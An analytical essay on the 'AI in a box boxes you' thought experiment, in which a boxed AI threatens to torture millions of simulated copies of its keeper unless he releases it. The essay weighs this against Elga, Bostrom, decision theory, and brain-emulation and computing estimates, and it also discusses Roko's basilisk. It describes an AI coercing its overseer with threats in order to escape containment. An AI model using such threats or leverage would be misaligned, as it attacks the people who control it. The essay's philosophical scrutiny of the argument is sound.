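# Simulating one person many times over: whether an AI could do it, and whether a person should act as if judged in simulation

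## The argument and where it came from

A computer powerful enough to simulate a human being could simulate the same person many times. Whoever controlled it could put each simulated person through a scenario, observe what they chose, and reward or punish them for it. If the simulated people share the memories of someone outside the computer and have the same experiences up to the moment of choosing, neither they nor the person outside can tell which one they are. Some people conclude that anyone might be in a simulation and should act as if a judge were watching. This thought experiment took shape in academic philosophy and on online forums between about 2001 and 2010, and it draws on the philosophy of mind, probability theory and the theory of rational choice.

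The *original* is the person outside any simulation. A *copy* is a simulated person whose experience feels identical to the original's up to the moment of choice. A *run* is one execution of a simulated person in one scenario, so a million runs of someone's evening produce a million copies of that person. The *simulator* is whoever builds and controls the runs, usually an AI.

### Dave and the boxed AI

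Stuart Armstrong, who writes on AI safety, gave the argument its best-known form in *The AI in a box boxes you*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum, dates the post to 2 February 2010. In the post, an AI is confined to a "box", where it can think and exchange text with its keeper, Dave, but can do nothing else unless he releases it. It has already tried and failed to persuade him. As Dave is about to leave, the AI threatens to create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for what the copy will experience as a thousand years, unless he lets it out.

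So far the threat can sway Dave only if he cares what happens to other people. The AI then gives him a reason to fear for himself. It says it will start every copy in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes earlier, replay his experiences since then, and torture only the copies that refuse to release it. It asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

Only the original Dave can release the AI, because a copy that types "yes" changes nothing in the room where the real computer stands. The AI therefore seeks his consent by arranging for him to have the same evidence as the copies and to think about it in the same way, so that any argument that persuades them will also persuade him. Dave can't conclude that he is the original just because the AI spoke of making the copies in the future tense. Every copy hears the same sentence, and any copy that infers from it that no copies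 exist yet is wrong.

*The Hour I First Believed*, a half-joking essay Scott Alexander published on Slate Star Codex for April Fools' Day 2018, retells the case and specifies when the AI made the copies and how many it made. The AI created a million simulated copies of Dave five minutes ago, and they and the real Dave are all hearing the same message. If Dave should think himself equally likely to be any of them, his chance of being a copy is 1,000,000 in 1,000,001, or about 99.9999 per cent. Alexander calls this manoeuvre "simulation capture".

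Armstrong also asked readers to suppose that Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy. This rules out the natural reply that the AI is bluffing, but only by assumption.

### Dr. Evil's duplicate

Most of the elements of this argument were in print six years before Armstrong's post. In 2004 the philosopher Adam Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, imagined a villain in an impregnable station on the moon who is about to destroy the Earth. Dr. Evil receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never issues false or misleading messages. The Force tells him that it has built a duplicate of him in a replica of the station, and that the duplicate is reading the same message at the same moment. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well; otherwise it will torture him.

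Dr. Evil knows that the world contains one Dr. Evil on the moon and one duplicate in a laboratory, but he does not know which of the two he is. That uncertainty undoes him, even though he does not care about duplicates. Philosophers call a belief *self-locating* if it concerns who, where or when one is, rather than what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with an everyday case from the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of spilled sugar round a supermarket looking for the shopper with the torn sack. Perry believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and fixed his own sack only when he realized that he was that shopper.

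Elga defends an *indifference principle*, which says that a person should give equal credence (degree of belief) to being each of several people in the same world whose experiences he or she cannot tell apart. Elga rejects as absurd the wider rule that drops the same-world restriction and gives equal credence to every predicament that would feel the same, since anyone who followed it would have to take seriously the bare possibility of being a brain in a vat. Dr. Evil, however, has been given evidence that a duplicate exists. He should therefore give a credence of one half to each identity, and Elga concludes that he should surrender.

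Dave's predicament has the same structure as the one in Elga's story, with one person, one threatener and one choice, but Armstrong makes one change that strengthens the threat and another that weakens it. He replaces the single duplicate with millions of copies, which raises the odds of being a copy from even to overwhelming. He also puts the copies in a program instead of a replica station, which raises the questions of whether a computer could be conscious and whether anyone could copy a man through a text terminal.

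### Bostrom's simulation argument

Dave and Dr. Evil start to doubt who they are because somebody has sent them a message. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a related doubt without any message in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003; first version May 2001). He starts from the idea that a technologically mature civilisation might run *ancestor simulations*, each simulating the whole mental history of humankind. He estimates that such a civilisation could run a huge number of them on a tiny share of its computing power.

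The argument requires the simulated people to have experiences, so Bostrom assumes *substrate independence*, the thesis that a suitably organised computer process would be conscious just as a brain is. He needs only the weaker claim that copying the brain's computational processes in fine detail, for instance down to individual synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), would in fact produce experience. He does not assume that a program would be conscious merely because it behaved like a human being.

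The core of the argument is a piece of counting. Let

- $f_P$ be the fraction of human-level civilisations that survive to a "posthuman" stage, at which they have most of the technology that physical law and available resources permit;
- $\bar{N}$ be the average number of ancestor simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs;
- $\bar{H}$ be the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it reaches that stage.

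For each civilisation that arises, $\bar{H}$ people live unsimulated lives on average and $f_P \bar{N} \bar{H}$ people live simulated ones. The fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is therefore

$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P\,\bar{N}\,\bar{H}}{f_P\,\bar{N}\,\bar{H} + \bar{H}}$$

$\bar{H}$ appears in every term and cancels. Bostrom then splits $\bar{N}$ into two factors: $f_I$, the fraction of posthuman civilisations with any interest in running ancestor simulations (and the means to do so), and $\bar{N}_I$, the average number that the interested ones run. This gives

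$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P\,f_I\,\bar{N}_I}{f_P\,f_I\,\bar{N}_I + 1}$$

Because $\bar{N}_I$ would be enormous, $f_{sim}$ is close to one unless $f_P$ or $f_I$ is tiny. If only one civilisation in a hundred survives, only one survivor in a hundred is interested in running simulations, and each interested one runs a million, the product of the three terms is 100 and $f_{sim}$ is 100/101, or about 99 per cent. With the same million simulations, $f_{sim}$ falls below a half only if the product of $f_P$ and $f_I$ is less than one in a million.

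So at least one of three things must be true. Either almost no civilisation at our level reaches the posthuman stage ($f_P \approx 0$), or almost none of those that reach it want to run ancestor simulations ($f_I \approx 0$), or almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation ($f_{sim} \approx 1$). Bostrom adds that in the last case, a person with no special evidence either way should set their credence in being simulated equal to $f_{sim}$.

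The argument does not prove that we live in a simulation, though people often remember it that way. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to spread one's credence roughly evenly over the three alternatives. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) he gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a figure. He adds that people who accept the argument often find one of the alternatives obvious but disagree about which one.

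### When the simulator picks one person

Bostrom's simulators run whole histories, and the people in them need not match anyone who ever lived outside. Armstrong's AI has to reproduce one man, Dave, with his memories and his last five minutes, which is much harder. But it is easier to get from the number of simulations to how strongly Dave should believe he is in one. Bostrom distinguishes simulated minds that are exactly like one's own from those that are only human in type, and he calls the first case, which is Dave's, the easiest for his indifference principle. Someone who doubts that we can compare ourselves with billions of simulated strangers might still accept that Dave can't rule out being one of several million simulated Daves.

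In the 2003 paper, Bostrom discusses simulations of a single person, which he calls "me-simulations", where everybody else is simulated only in enough detail to avoid suspicion. He gives little weight to the idea that one is living in one. Each ancestor simulation holds roughly 100 billion people, so there would have to be about 100 billion times as many me-simulations as ancestor simulations before most simulated people lived in a me-simulation. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who infers from the general simulation argument that an AI is simulating them in particular. It matters much less for Dave, because he is comparing himself only with people who have just heard an AI threaten them by name, and he has a trustworthy report that nearly all of those are copies. According to the FAQ, some people may have more reason than others to suspect they are in a partial simulation, because simulators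 might take a special interest in world-historical figures and simulate them out of proportion to their numbers.

The simulation argument also doesn't tell a person how to behave. Bostrom speculates that if nobody can be sure of living at the bottom level of reality, everybody has to consider that their simulators may reward or punish them, "based perhaps on moral criteria". Even the unsimulated civilisation would have a reason to behave well, because it would not know that it was unsimulated. This is the closest his paper comes to saying that one should live as if under judgement, and he does not rely on it. His practical advice in the FAQ is to live much as one would outside a simulation, "brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep", and being kind to people and animals. His advice can be this relaxed because his simulators have announced no standard, whereas Armstrong's AI has told Dave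 exactly which choice it will punish.

### Choosing without knowing which one you are

If Dave is nearly sure that he is a copy, whether he should give in depends on what makes a choice rational, and decision theorists disagree about that. Their standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor sets out two boxes, a transparent one containing a thousand dollars and an opaque one, and a chooser may take either the opaque box alone or both. The predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the chooser would take both.

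*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose expected causal effects are best. The prediction is already made, so taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more whatever the opaque box contains, and CDT recommends taking both. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that would be the best news about how things stand. People who take one box almost always find a million dollars, so taking one box is better news, and EDT recommends it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the contrast as one between efficacy and auspiciousness.

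*Policy choice* means following the rule one would have wanted to commit to before knowing which situation one was in. In Newcomb's problem, that rule is to take one box. LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* page credits the computer scientist Wei Dai with a version in which the best policy is a mapping from observations to actions, chosen using the beliefs one held at the outset. Dave would therefore ask what rule a keeper should want to have adopted before the AI spoke. The answer might differ a good deal from what looks prudent to a frightened man who thinks he is probably in a simulation.

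Newcomb's problem also has a closer tie to Dave's case. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson suggests that a reliable predictor of a person's choice would need a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of that person. If so, the person wondering which boxes to take might be the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, list versions of this idea going back to 2005 and work out how far it can go. A follower of CDT who may be inside the predictor's simulation has an ordinary causal reason to take one box, because taking one box in the simulation leads the predictor to fill it. Doubt about whether one is in the simulation can therefore alter what CDT recommends, even though the theory itself is unmodified.

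The two cases differ, though, in who receives the payoff. In Newcomb's problem, the simulated chooser earns money for the person outside, and the reasoning assumes that the simulated chooser cares about that person's gain. In Dave's case, the copy's choice decides what happens to the copy, so the reasoning works even if the copy is selfish.

### The six premises

Put together, the argument that a person should act as if judged in simulation has six premises:

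1. A simulator can copy a particular person.
2. Runs are cheap enough for the simulator to make very many of them.
3. The copies are conscious, and each counts separately.
4. A person in this position should therefore give high credence to being a copy.
5. A person who may well be a copy should do what the simulator wants.
6. The simulator would carry out what it threatens or promises.

Premise 3 combines two claims, that the copies have experiences and that identical experiences count separately. If the copies had no experiences, Dave could be sure that he was the original because he has some. If they had experiences but identical ones did not count separately, a million runs might count for no more than one. Slate Star Codex raises a similar possibility, that two copies of one consciousness may be a single stream of experience until something makes them differ.

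The "therefore" in premise 4 requires further, unstated evidence. The fact that an AI *could* make a million copies of Dave gives him no reason to think that one has. He needs grounds for believing that the runs take place, and a principle such as Elga's to turn the number of copies into a credence. Premise 5 depends on premise 6, because a copy has no selfish motive to obey if the simulator will treat him the same way whatever he does.

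Someone who thought each of the six premises 80 per cent likely, and independent of the others, would give all six together a probability of only about 26 per cent. That is still too high to dismiss a threat of a thousand years of torture, and a simulator could always threaten more.

In Armstrong's story, most of the conditions on the list are met for Dave. The AI can copy him, it has the computing power for millions of runs, the copies are conscious, and it keeps its word. An ordinary person has none of these assurances and has heard no message. The argument has still been extended to ordinary people, through Roko's basilisk (a 2010 thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who knew it might exist and did not help to build it) and through gentler versions in which the AI rewards people. In Alexander's essay, a benevolent superintelligence simulates people at the moment of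 their deaths and treats them according to how they lived, so anyone who foresaw this would have a motive to live well. Without the message, a person has to work out alone whether any simulator is running copies of them and which choices it would reward.

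## What it takes to copy a particular person

The argument's first premise is that a simulator could copy a particular person, as Armstrong's AI says it will copy Dave. How hard this would be depends on how close the likeness must be, and a close likeness would require enormously more data than a loose one.

### Four grades of likeness

| Grade | What the simulator needs | What the result could serve for |
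|---|---|---|
| Full emulation | A scan of this person's brain, fine enough to show synapses and perhaps molecules, along with recordings of its activity | A copy in the strict sense, whom the simulator could question, punish or reward |
| Reconstruction from records | Everything the person left behind in writing, sound and pictures, and enough knowledge of human brains to fill in the rest | A stand-in who would take himself for the original but have some invented memories |
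| Behavioural model | An interview, a set of survey answers or a stock of messages | Predicting what the person would say or do |
| Simulated stranger | General knowledge of people and a description of the situation | Filling the same situation with people who are nobody in particular |

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes. The report gives a language model trained on a person's diary as an example that falls short. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

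Only a full emulation would reliably be a copy in the sense the argument needs. A reconstruction would be one only by luck, because the simulator has to invent whatever the records leave out. The reconstructed person might not notice these inventions, though. A reconstructed Dave with an invented primary school would remember that school and have nothing outside the simulation to check the memory against. So Dave can't establish that he is the original by recalling a private memory that the AI had no way of learning, because a reconstruction could do the same and feel just as sure.

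Scanning also poses a timing problem. To map a brain's wiring today, researchers preserve the brain chemically after death, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image them. An emulation made from such a scan would remember the person's life up to the end. That fits Alexander's story, in which a superintelligence simulates people at the moment of their deaths, better than Armstrong's, in which Dave is alive and at work. To copy Dave as he is now, the AI would need a scanner that left him unharmed or a way to reconstruct his brain's current state from a later scan.

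### The information gap

An early objection to Armstrong's story is that his AI can communicate only through a text terminal. However intelligent it is, it can't get information from a conversation that the conversation doesn't contain.

In the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely mapped, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, Zanichelli and colleagues report about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If the same ratio held there, the number of synapses would be

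$$86\times10^{9}\times\frac{523\times10^{6}}{120{,}000}\approx 3.7\times10^{14}$$

The ratio varies between species and between parts of the brain, so the true number of synapses could be anywhere from about $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$. If four bits, which allow sixteen levels, are enough to record the strength of each synapse, the strengths alone take up about $1.5\times10^{15}$ bits, or 190 terabytes. This leaves out which neurons each synapse joins. For simulations of a mouse brain, Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At that rate, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, roughly ten times as much as the strengths alone.

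Researchers who build language-model imitations of named people have measured how much text they collect from each. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed people for two hours each and collected an average of 6,491 words per person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used each person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters. The table compares these amounts with three other quantities, assuming six characters per word and eight bits per character.

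| Text | Bits | How many times larger the synapse figure is |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of typing at a terminal, at 40 words a minute | $1.2\times10^{5}$ | 13 billion |
| One interview by Park and colleagues | $3.1\times10^{5}$ | 5 billion |
| One set of answers used by Peng and colleagues | $1.0\times10^{6}$ | 1.5 billion |
| A thousand words a day for fifty years | $8.8\times10^{8}$ | 1.7 million |
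| Talking at the pace of the interviews, sixteen hours a day for eighty years | $7.3\times10^{10}$ | 21,000 |

Eight bits per character is a high estimate, because English is so repetitive that a good compression program would make all of these files several times smaller.

The comparison overstates how much data the AI would need. Human brains have a great deal in common, so an AI that understood brains in general would need only the data that sets Dave apart. Nobody knows how much data that is. For fifty years of daily writing to be enough, it would have to be less than a millionth of the synapse data, and the writing would have to contain it. The second condition is harder to meet, because a person's letters repeat the same few opinions and leave out most of what the person remembers.

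The AI could also say that it will copy Dave later, once it has escaped by some other route and has access to brain scanners. The delay wouldn't help Dave tell whether he is a copy. But the AI would still need the state of Dave's brain during the conversation, and if nobody recorded it at the time, the AI would have to infer it from whatever traces remain.

A better reply is that the AI doesn't need Dave's whole brain, because it cares about only one decision. A choice between opening the box and leaving it shut carries at most one bit of information, and modest knowledge of a person can supply much of it. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) imagines a predictor in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. Using perhaps church membership lists, library lending records or bowling scores, it is right 80 per cent of the time about how people will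 choose in Newcomb's problem, without simulating anybody's thoughts.

This answers anyone who doubts that the AI could foresee what Dave will do. With a decent forecast, the AI could judge whether a threat was worth making and how to word it. But a forecast doesn't put Dave's identity in doubt. For that, the simulator has to create somebody with experiences like his, and a table of odds drawn from bowling scores has no experiences. (Whether a much richer behavioural model might have some belongs to the dispute about consciousness.)

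### Where brain emulation stands

Emulating a brain involves recording its activity while it is alive, mapping its structure, and building a model that runs. Mapping has come furthest of the three. Neuroscientists have had a *connectome*, a full wiring diagram of a nervous system, for the roundworm *C. elegans* (about 300 neurons) since 1986. The largest finished connectome covers the entire central nervous system of a male fruit fly, with about 166,000 neurons. Google, the Janelia Research Campus and their partners announced it in September 2026 in the post *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026).

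Maps of mammal brains are far less complete. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is about 0.2 per cent of a mouse's brain. The largest piece of human brain imaged at the level of synapses, also about a cubic millimetre, comes from the temporal cortex and is 0.00007 per cent of the whole brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, people had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

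Models built on the small connectomes reproduce some behaviour. Worm models with simulated bodies perform basic worm movements. Models of the fly's whole brain have correctly predicted how neurons respond, and what particular circuits do, when a fly feeds or grooms itself. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) describes hobbyist developers who connected models of the male fly's wiring to *Doom*, *Minecraft* and Bitcoin trading. Such demonstrations are weak evidence that the model behaves like a fly, because a programmer can attach a neural output to anything.

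The successes so far are even weaker evidence that anyone can copy a particular fly, because they concern what flies in general do, while Premise 1 is about an individual. Genetically identical flies have stable quirks. For example, one tends to turn left and another right, and the bias lasts for days. A copy of a given fly should turn the way that fly did. To check this, researchers would need recordings of behaviour or brain activity from the same animal whose wiring they mapped, and Zanichelli and colleagues call datasets that match structure with function in one individual "exceptionally rare".

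Sceptics object that there is still no convincing digital worm. An essay on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report replies that there wasn't even one computational model of a worm when the Blue Brain Project set out to simulate a rodent brain in 2005, and that there are now several prototypes, along with reconstructed insect brains. That is a fair account of the progress, but it doesn't answer the objection. Forty years after the worm's wiring diagram appeared, work on its three hundred neurons still hasn't settled which details a model has to include.

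The wiring diagram leaves out a lot. Electron microscopy shows which neurons touch but reveals little about the molecules that determine how strongly one affects another. Most models omit *neuromodulators*, the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, and few include the lasting changes in connections by which brains learn. Nobody has settled whether a faithful emulation must also include individual proteins or the glial cells that surround neurons. Recordings of activity could fill some of the gaps, but no one has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts cover about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in *C. elegans*, but too slowly to detect single spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent whole-brain recording in mammals for the foreseeable future, so anyone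 building a human emulation would have to infer function from structure.

The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about \$16,500 for the first worm to about \$100 for recent zebrafish larvae, but even at \$100 per neuron, a human brain would cost \$8.6 trillion. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, who helped write the 2025 survey, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost \$200–300 million and having people correct the tracing would cost another \$7–21 billion. Software has since taken over much of the correction, and Zanichelli and colleagues now estimate that correction costs about as much as imaging, at least for cubic-millimetre pieces of mammalian brain.

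The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) judges that models of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a simulation of a human brain is "likely a few decades away". A superhuman AI might beat that timetable by a wide margin. But the summary says the main barrier is experimental data, not hardware or algorithms, and better algorithms would not give an AI in a box the images it needs of Dave's cortex.

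### Language models that imitate individuals

Many behavioural models of named people already exist, and researchers have tested their accuracy. Park and colleagues first posted their study in November 2024 and have since revised it with a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5. They recruited 1,052 American adults, chosen to match the country's population on age, sex, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours on their life and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

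To simulate someone, the researchers put that person's interview or survey answers into the language model's prompt and told it to respond as that person would. They withheld the answers they were testing and dropped test questions that overlapped too closely with the prompt. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, the model's answers agreed with the real person's as follows.

| Source of the prediction | Agreement with the person's own answers |
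|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model, also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

With both kinds of data, the simulation's accuracy is about two-thirds of the way from that of always guessing the most common answer to the rate at which people agree with themselves. The choice of measure matters a good deal. The first version of the study reported a "relative accuracy" of 85 per cent, which is accuracy divided by people's agreement with themselves. Always guessing the most common answer would score 75 per cent on that measure in the revised data.

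Much of the gain comes from very little text. When the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, leaving about 1,300 words, the model still matched 67.1 per cent of the answers. This supports the view that predicting a person's answers takes far less information than a brain holds. It also suggests that the benefit of additional interview text diminishes quickly, and that a longer interview alone wouldn't produce a copy of the person.

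The study's games come closest to Dave's situation because something was at stake in them, and the extra information did not help there. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with interviews and surveys combined. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28. People's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. The simulated players leaned too far towards the choices that would earn them the most money. A model can apparently learn what someone believes about religion and the family without learning what they do when they have something to lose.

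Peng and colleagues set a harder test and got weaker results. They took participants from an existing dataset, built a "digital twin" of each from the 500 or so answers on file, and invited the people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from political attitudes to luxury goods. In all, 1,784 people took part. For most outcomes, the researchers measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. The twins scored 0.748, a model given only fourteen demographic facts scored 0.746, a model given no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The difference between the twins and the demographic model was not statistically significant.

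The twins did slightly better when measured by correlation across people. The correlation for a question approaches 1 when the people who score high on it have twins who also score high. The twins averaged 0.20, against 0.15 for demographics alone, so they captured something individual, but not much.

The two studies used different questions and measures, so it is hard to say how far they disagree. Park and colleagues checked their revised simulations for the faults that Peng and colleagues had found. Simulations given only demographic facts agreed with the real person 61 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation, which had no information about that person, 75 per cent of the time. Simulations given interviews and surveys agreed with the real person 73 per cent of the time and with the generic simulation 64 per cent. Richer data can therefore produce a recognisable individual. But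 the interviews contained direct answers to about one test question in ten and grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about new things. The question of whether to release an AI that threatens torture would also be new to almost anybody.

Two papers from 2026 add to the doubts about how to score these models. *InterviewSim* criticises earlier evaluations for comparing overall personality profiles instead of checking whether a simulated reply matches what the person said. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, published in November, tested whether models could use samples of people's writing to fill in personality questionnaires for them. Many models gave answers close to the population average, which keeps the average error low because most people are near the average. To capture individuality, a model must get unusual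 people right, and the clearest successes were confined to a few combinations of model and trait. GPT-4, an old model by now, did best.

### Neal's limits on simulating thought

A behavioural model can be fairly good, but Neal argues that near-perfect prediction, say 9,999 times in 10,000, would require simulating the person's thoughts in detail. No amount of statistics about similar people would be enough, because a choice may depend on whether a certain memory surfaces while the person deliberates, or on whether their pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation.

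Neal's pencil example also shows why a brain scan wouldn't be enough. The predictor has to simulate the room too, including anything that might catch the person's attention, and seal the real room so that nothing unexpected gets in. Armstrong's AI knows every word that has passed through the terminal, but it doesn't know that the radiator is ticking or that Dave skipped lunch. If it invented a radiator, the copies would hear it, but their experience would not match Dave's actual last five minutes.

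Quantum physics also makes a perfect simulation of a person impossible, even in principle. In a classical world, a predictor could in principle measure the position and velocity of every molecule in someone's body as precisely as it liked, without disturbing the person, and calculate what they would do next. In quantum theory, only the wave function evolves predictably, and by the *no-cloning theorem* nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state without disturbing it.

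A good copy might still be possible. Thought might depend only on fairly coarse features of the brain, such as the strengths of its synapses, which a scanner could measure without disturbing anything that matters. Neal calls this an empirical question that nobody can yet answer. He guesses that a simulator could in principle create a conscious being quite similar to the original, but that for some people the simulated version would have a significant chance of choosing differently, because small errors in a memory or in the timing of a reaction would grow large enough to change the decision.

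These limits weaken the AI's ability to predict Dave more than they weaken its threat against him. Suppose the AI emulates Dave from a slightly inaccurate scan, and after two minutes the emulation's thoughts diverge from his. The emulation still remembers Dave's life and still sits in front of what looks like Dave's terminal, so neither of them can tell from his own thoughts whether he is the original. But the AI can no longer be sure that the original will do whatever the copies do, which matters to some of the decision rules and not to others.

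A mind that already runs on a digital computer has no such protection. Neal points out that a predictor could easily copy the state of an AI program, run the copy in the same artificial surroundings on a faster machine, and know exactly what the original would choose before it chose.

### Simulating people in Dave's position

A simulator that lacks the data to copy Dave could do something simpler and simulate other people in the same predicament. Each would have a terminal, a boxed AI and a reason to hesitate, but their names and childhoods could be invented, and one might even be called Dave. If there were several million such people, Dave could hardly assume that he wasn't one of them.

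Simulating strangers instead of a particular person avoids the information gap almost completely. To build a stranger with experiences, the simulator would still need to know how to emulate a human brain, but it could learn that from scans of other people and vary the details. Simulating only a stranger's outward behaviour already takes little computing power. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and did not learn from interviews or individual records. It got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 per cent of the time. On survey questions it had not seen, about 4.5 per cent of its simulated answers would have to change for the overall distribution to match the real one, compared with 5.1 per cent for a statistical model that used demographics. A simulator of strangers would need only this kind of accuracy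 about populations.

However, this reply loses much of what copying Dave would provide. Even if a million strangers surrender, the AI has no assurance that Dave will, and Dave can't treat their choices as a guide to his own. Elga's indifference principle doesn't cover the strangers either, because their memories differ from Dave's. To give any weight to being one of them, Dave needs a broader principle, closer to the one Bostrom applies to minds that are merely human in type, and some account of which people to count. Premise 1 then hardly matters, and the argument has to rely on premise 4 for the support that copying was supposed to provide.

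## What many runs would cost

Premise 2 is that a simulator could have enough computing power to run the same person very many times. If it already has the data for a good copy of Dave, the computation it needs depends on how much computation a brain performs each second, how many runs it makes and how long each one lasts. The simulator chooses the number and length of the runs, but estimates of the brain's computation per second differ by a factor of at least a thousand.

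### How much computing one brain takes

Bostrom uses two estimates of the computing needed to simulate a human brain. The lower one, about $10^{14}$ operations per second, comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Programmers had already reproduced the way a small piece of nervous tissue in the retina sharpens contrast, and Moravec scaled up the computing this took to the size of the whole brain. The higher estimate, $10^{16}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second, comes from multiplying the number of synapses by how often signals cross them. For example, $10^{15}$ synapses at 100 signals a second would make $10^{17}$ events a second. Bostrom allows that modelling the insides of synapses could take more computing, but he also expects savings, because neurons are noisy and the brain probably uses many of them to do what one reliable processor could.

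Carlsmith (2020) reached a similar range in a much longer investigation for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods of estimation. He finds $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second plausible, thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ is enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain takes more than $10^{21}$.

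One of his methods derives an upper limit from the brain's energy use. By *Landauer's principle*, erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ gives off at least $kT\ln 2$ of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. A brain running on about 20 watts at body temperature can therefore erase at most about $7\times10^{21}$ bits a second.

However, Carlsmith estimates what it takes to perform tasks as well as a brain does, and an emulation must also reproduce the brain's workings. His figures could be too low for emulation, so $10^{21}$ is a useful pessimistic case.

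Bostrom estimates the computation needed to simulate the whole mental history of humankind by multiplying 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year and $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second. He gives the result as $10^{33}$ to $10^{36}$ operations, but the product is actually $1.5\times10^{34}$ to $1.5\times10^{37}$. He compares the total with the capacity of a computer the mass of a large planet, which Robert Bradbury roughly estimated at $10^{42}$ operations per second in a 1999 manuscript. That computer could perform even the corrected upper figure in 15 millionths of a second, so the error doesn't weaken Bostrom's argument.

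### The bill for Armstrong's threat

If Armstrong's AI made three million copies and carried out its threat on all of them, they would together live through

$$3\times10^{6}\times1000\times3.16\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds}\approx9.5\times10^{16}\ \text{seconds},$$

or three billion years of experience. At $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second, that comes to about $10^{31}$ to $10^{34}$ operations.

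Before it can punish anyone, the AI has to replay the five minutes that lead up to the choice. Doing this for three million copies means simulating $9\times10^{8}$ seconds, which takes about $10^{23}$ to $10^{26}$ operations. A thousand years is about 100 million times as long as five minutes, so punishing a copy for a thousand years takes about 100 million times as much computation as finding out what it will choose. This ratio is the same however much computation it takes to simulate a brain.

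How long the work takes depends on the machine. The world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026). The research group Epoch AI projected that from July 2026 the site would match 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second at the low precision usual in AI work, which gives Colossus 2 roughly $1.1\times10^{21}$. (The engineer Eric Drexler once outlined a design for a computer about as fast that would be the size of a sugar cube, not counting cooling and power supply.) All the AI chips in the world were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026).

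| Machine | Operations per second | Replaying five minutes, three million copies | A thousand years each, three million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand H100s | $10^{18}$ | One day to three years | 300,000 to 300 million years |
| Colossus 2 | $1.1\times10^{21}$ | 80 seconds to 23 hours | 270 to 270,000 years |
| All AI chips, January 2026 | $1.5\times10^{22}$ | 6 seconds to 1.7 hours | 20 to 20,000 years |
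| Bostrom's planet-sized computer | $10^{42}$ | Less than $10^{-16}$ seconds | $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-8}$ seconds |

If simulating a brain takes $10^{21}$ operations a second, Colossus 2 would need 26 years to run the replay and 2.7 billion years to run the punishment. The planet-sized computer would still need less than a thousandth of a second for both.

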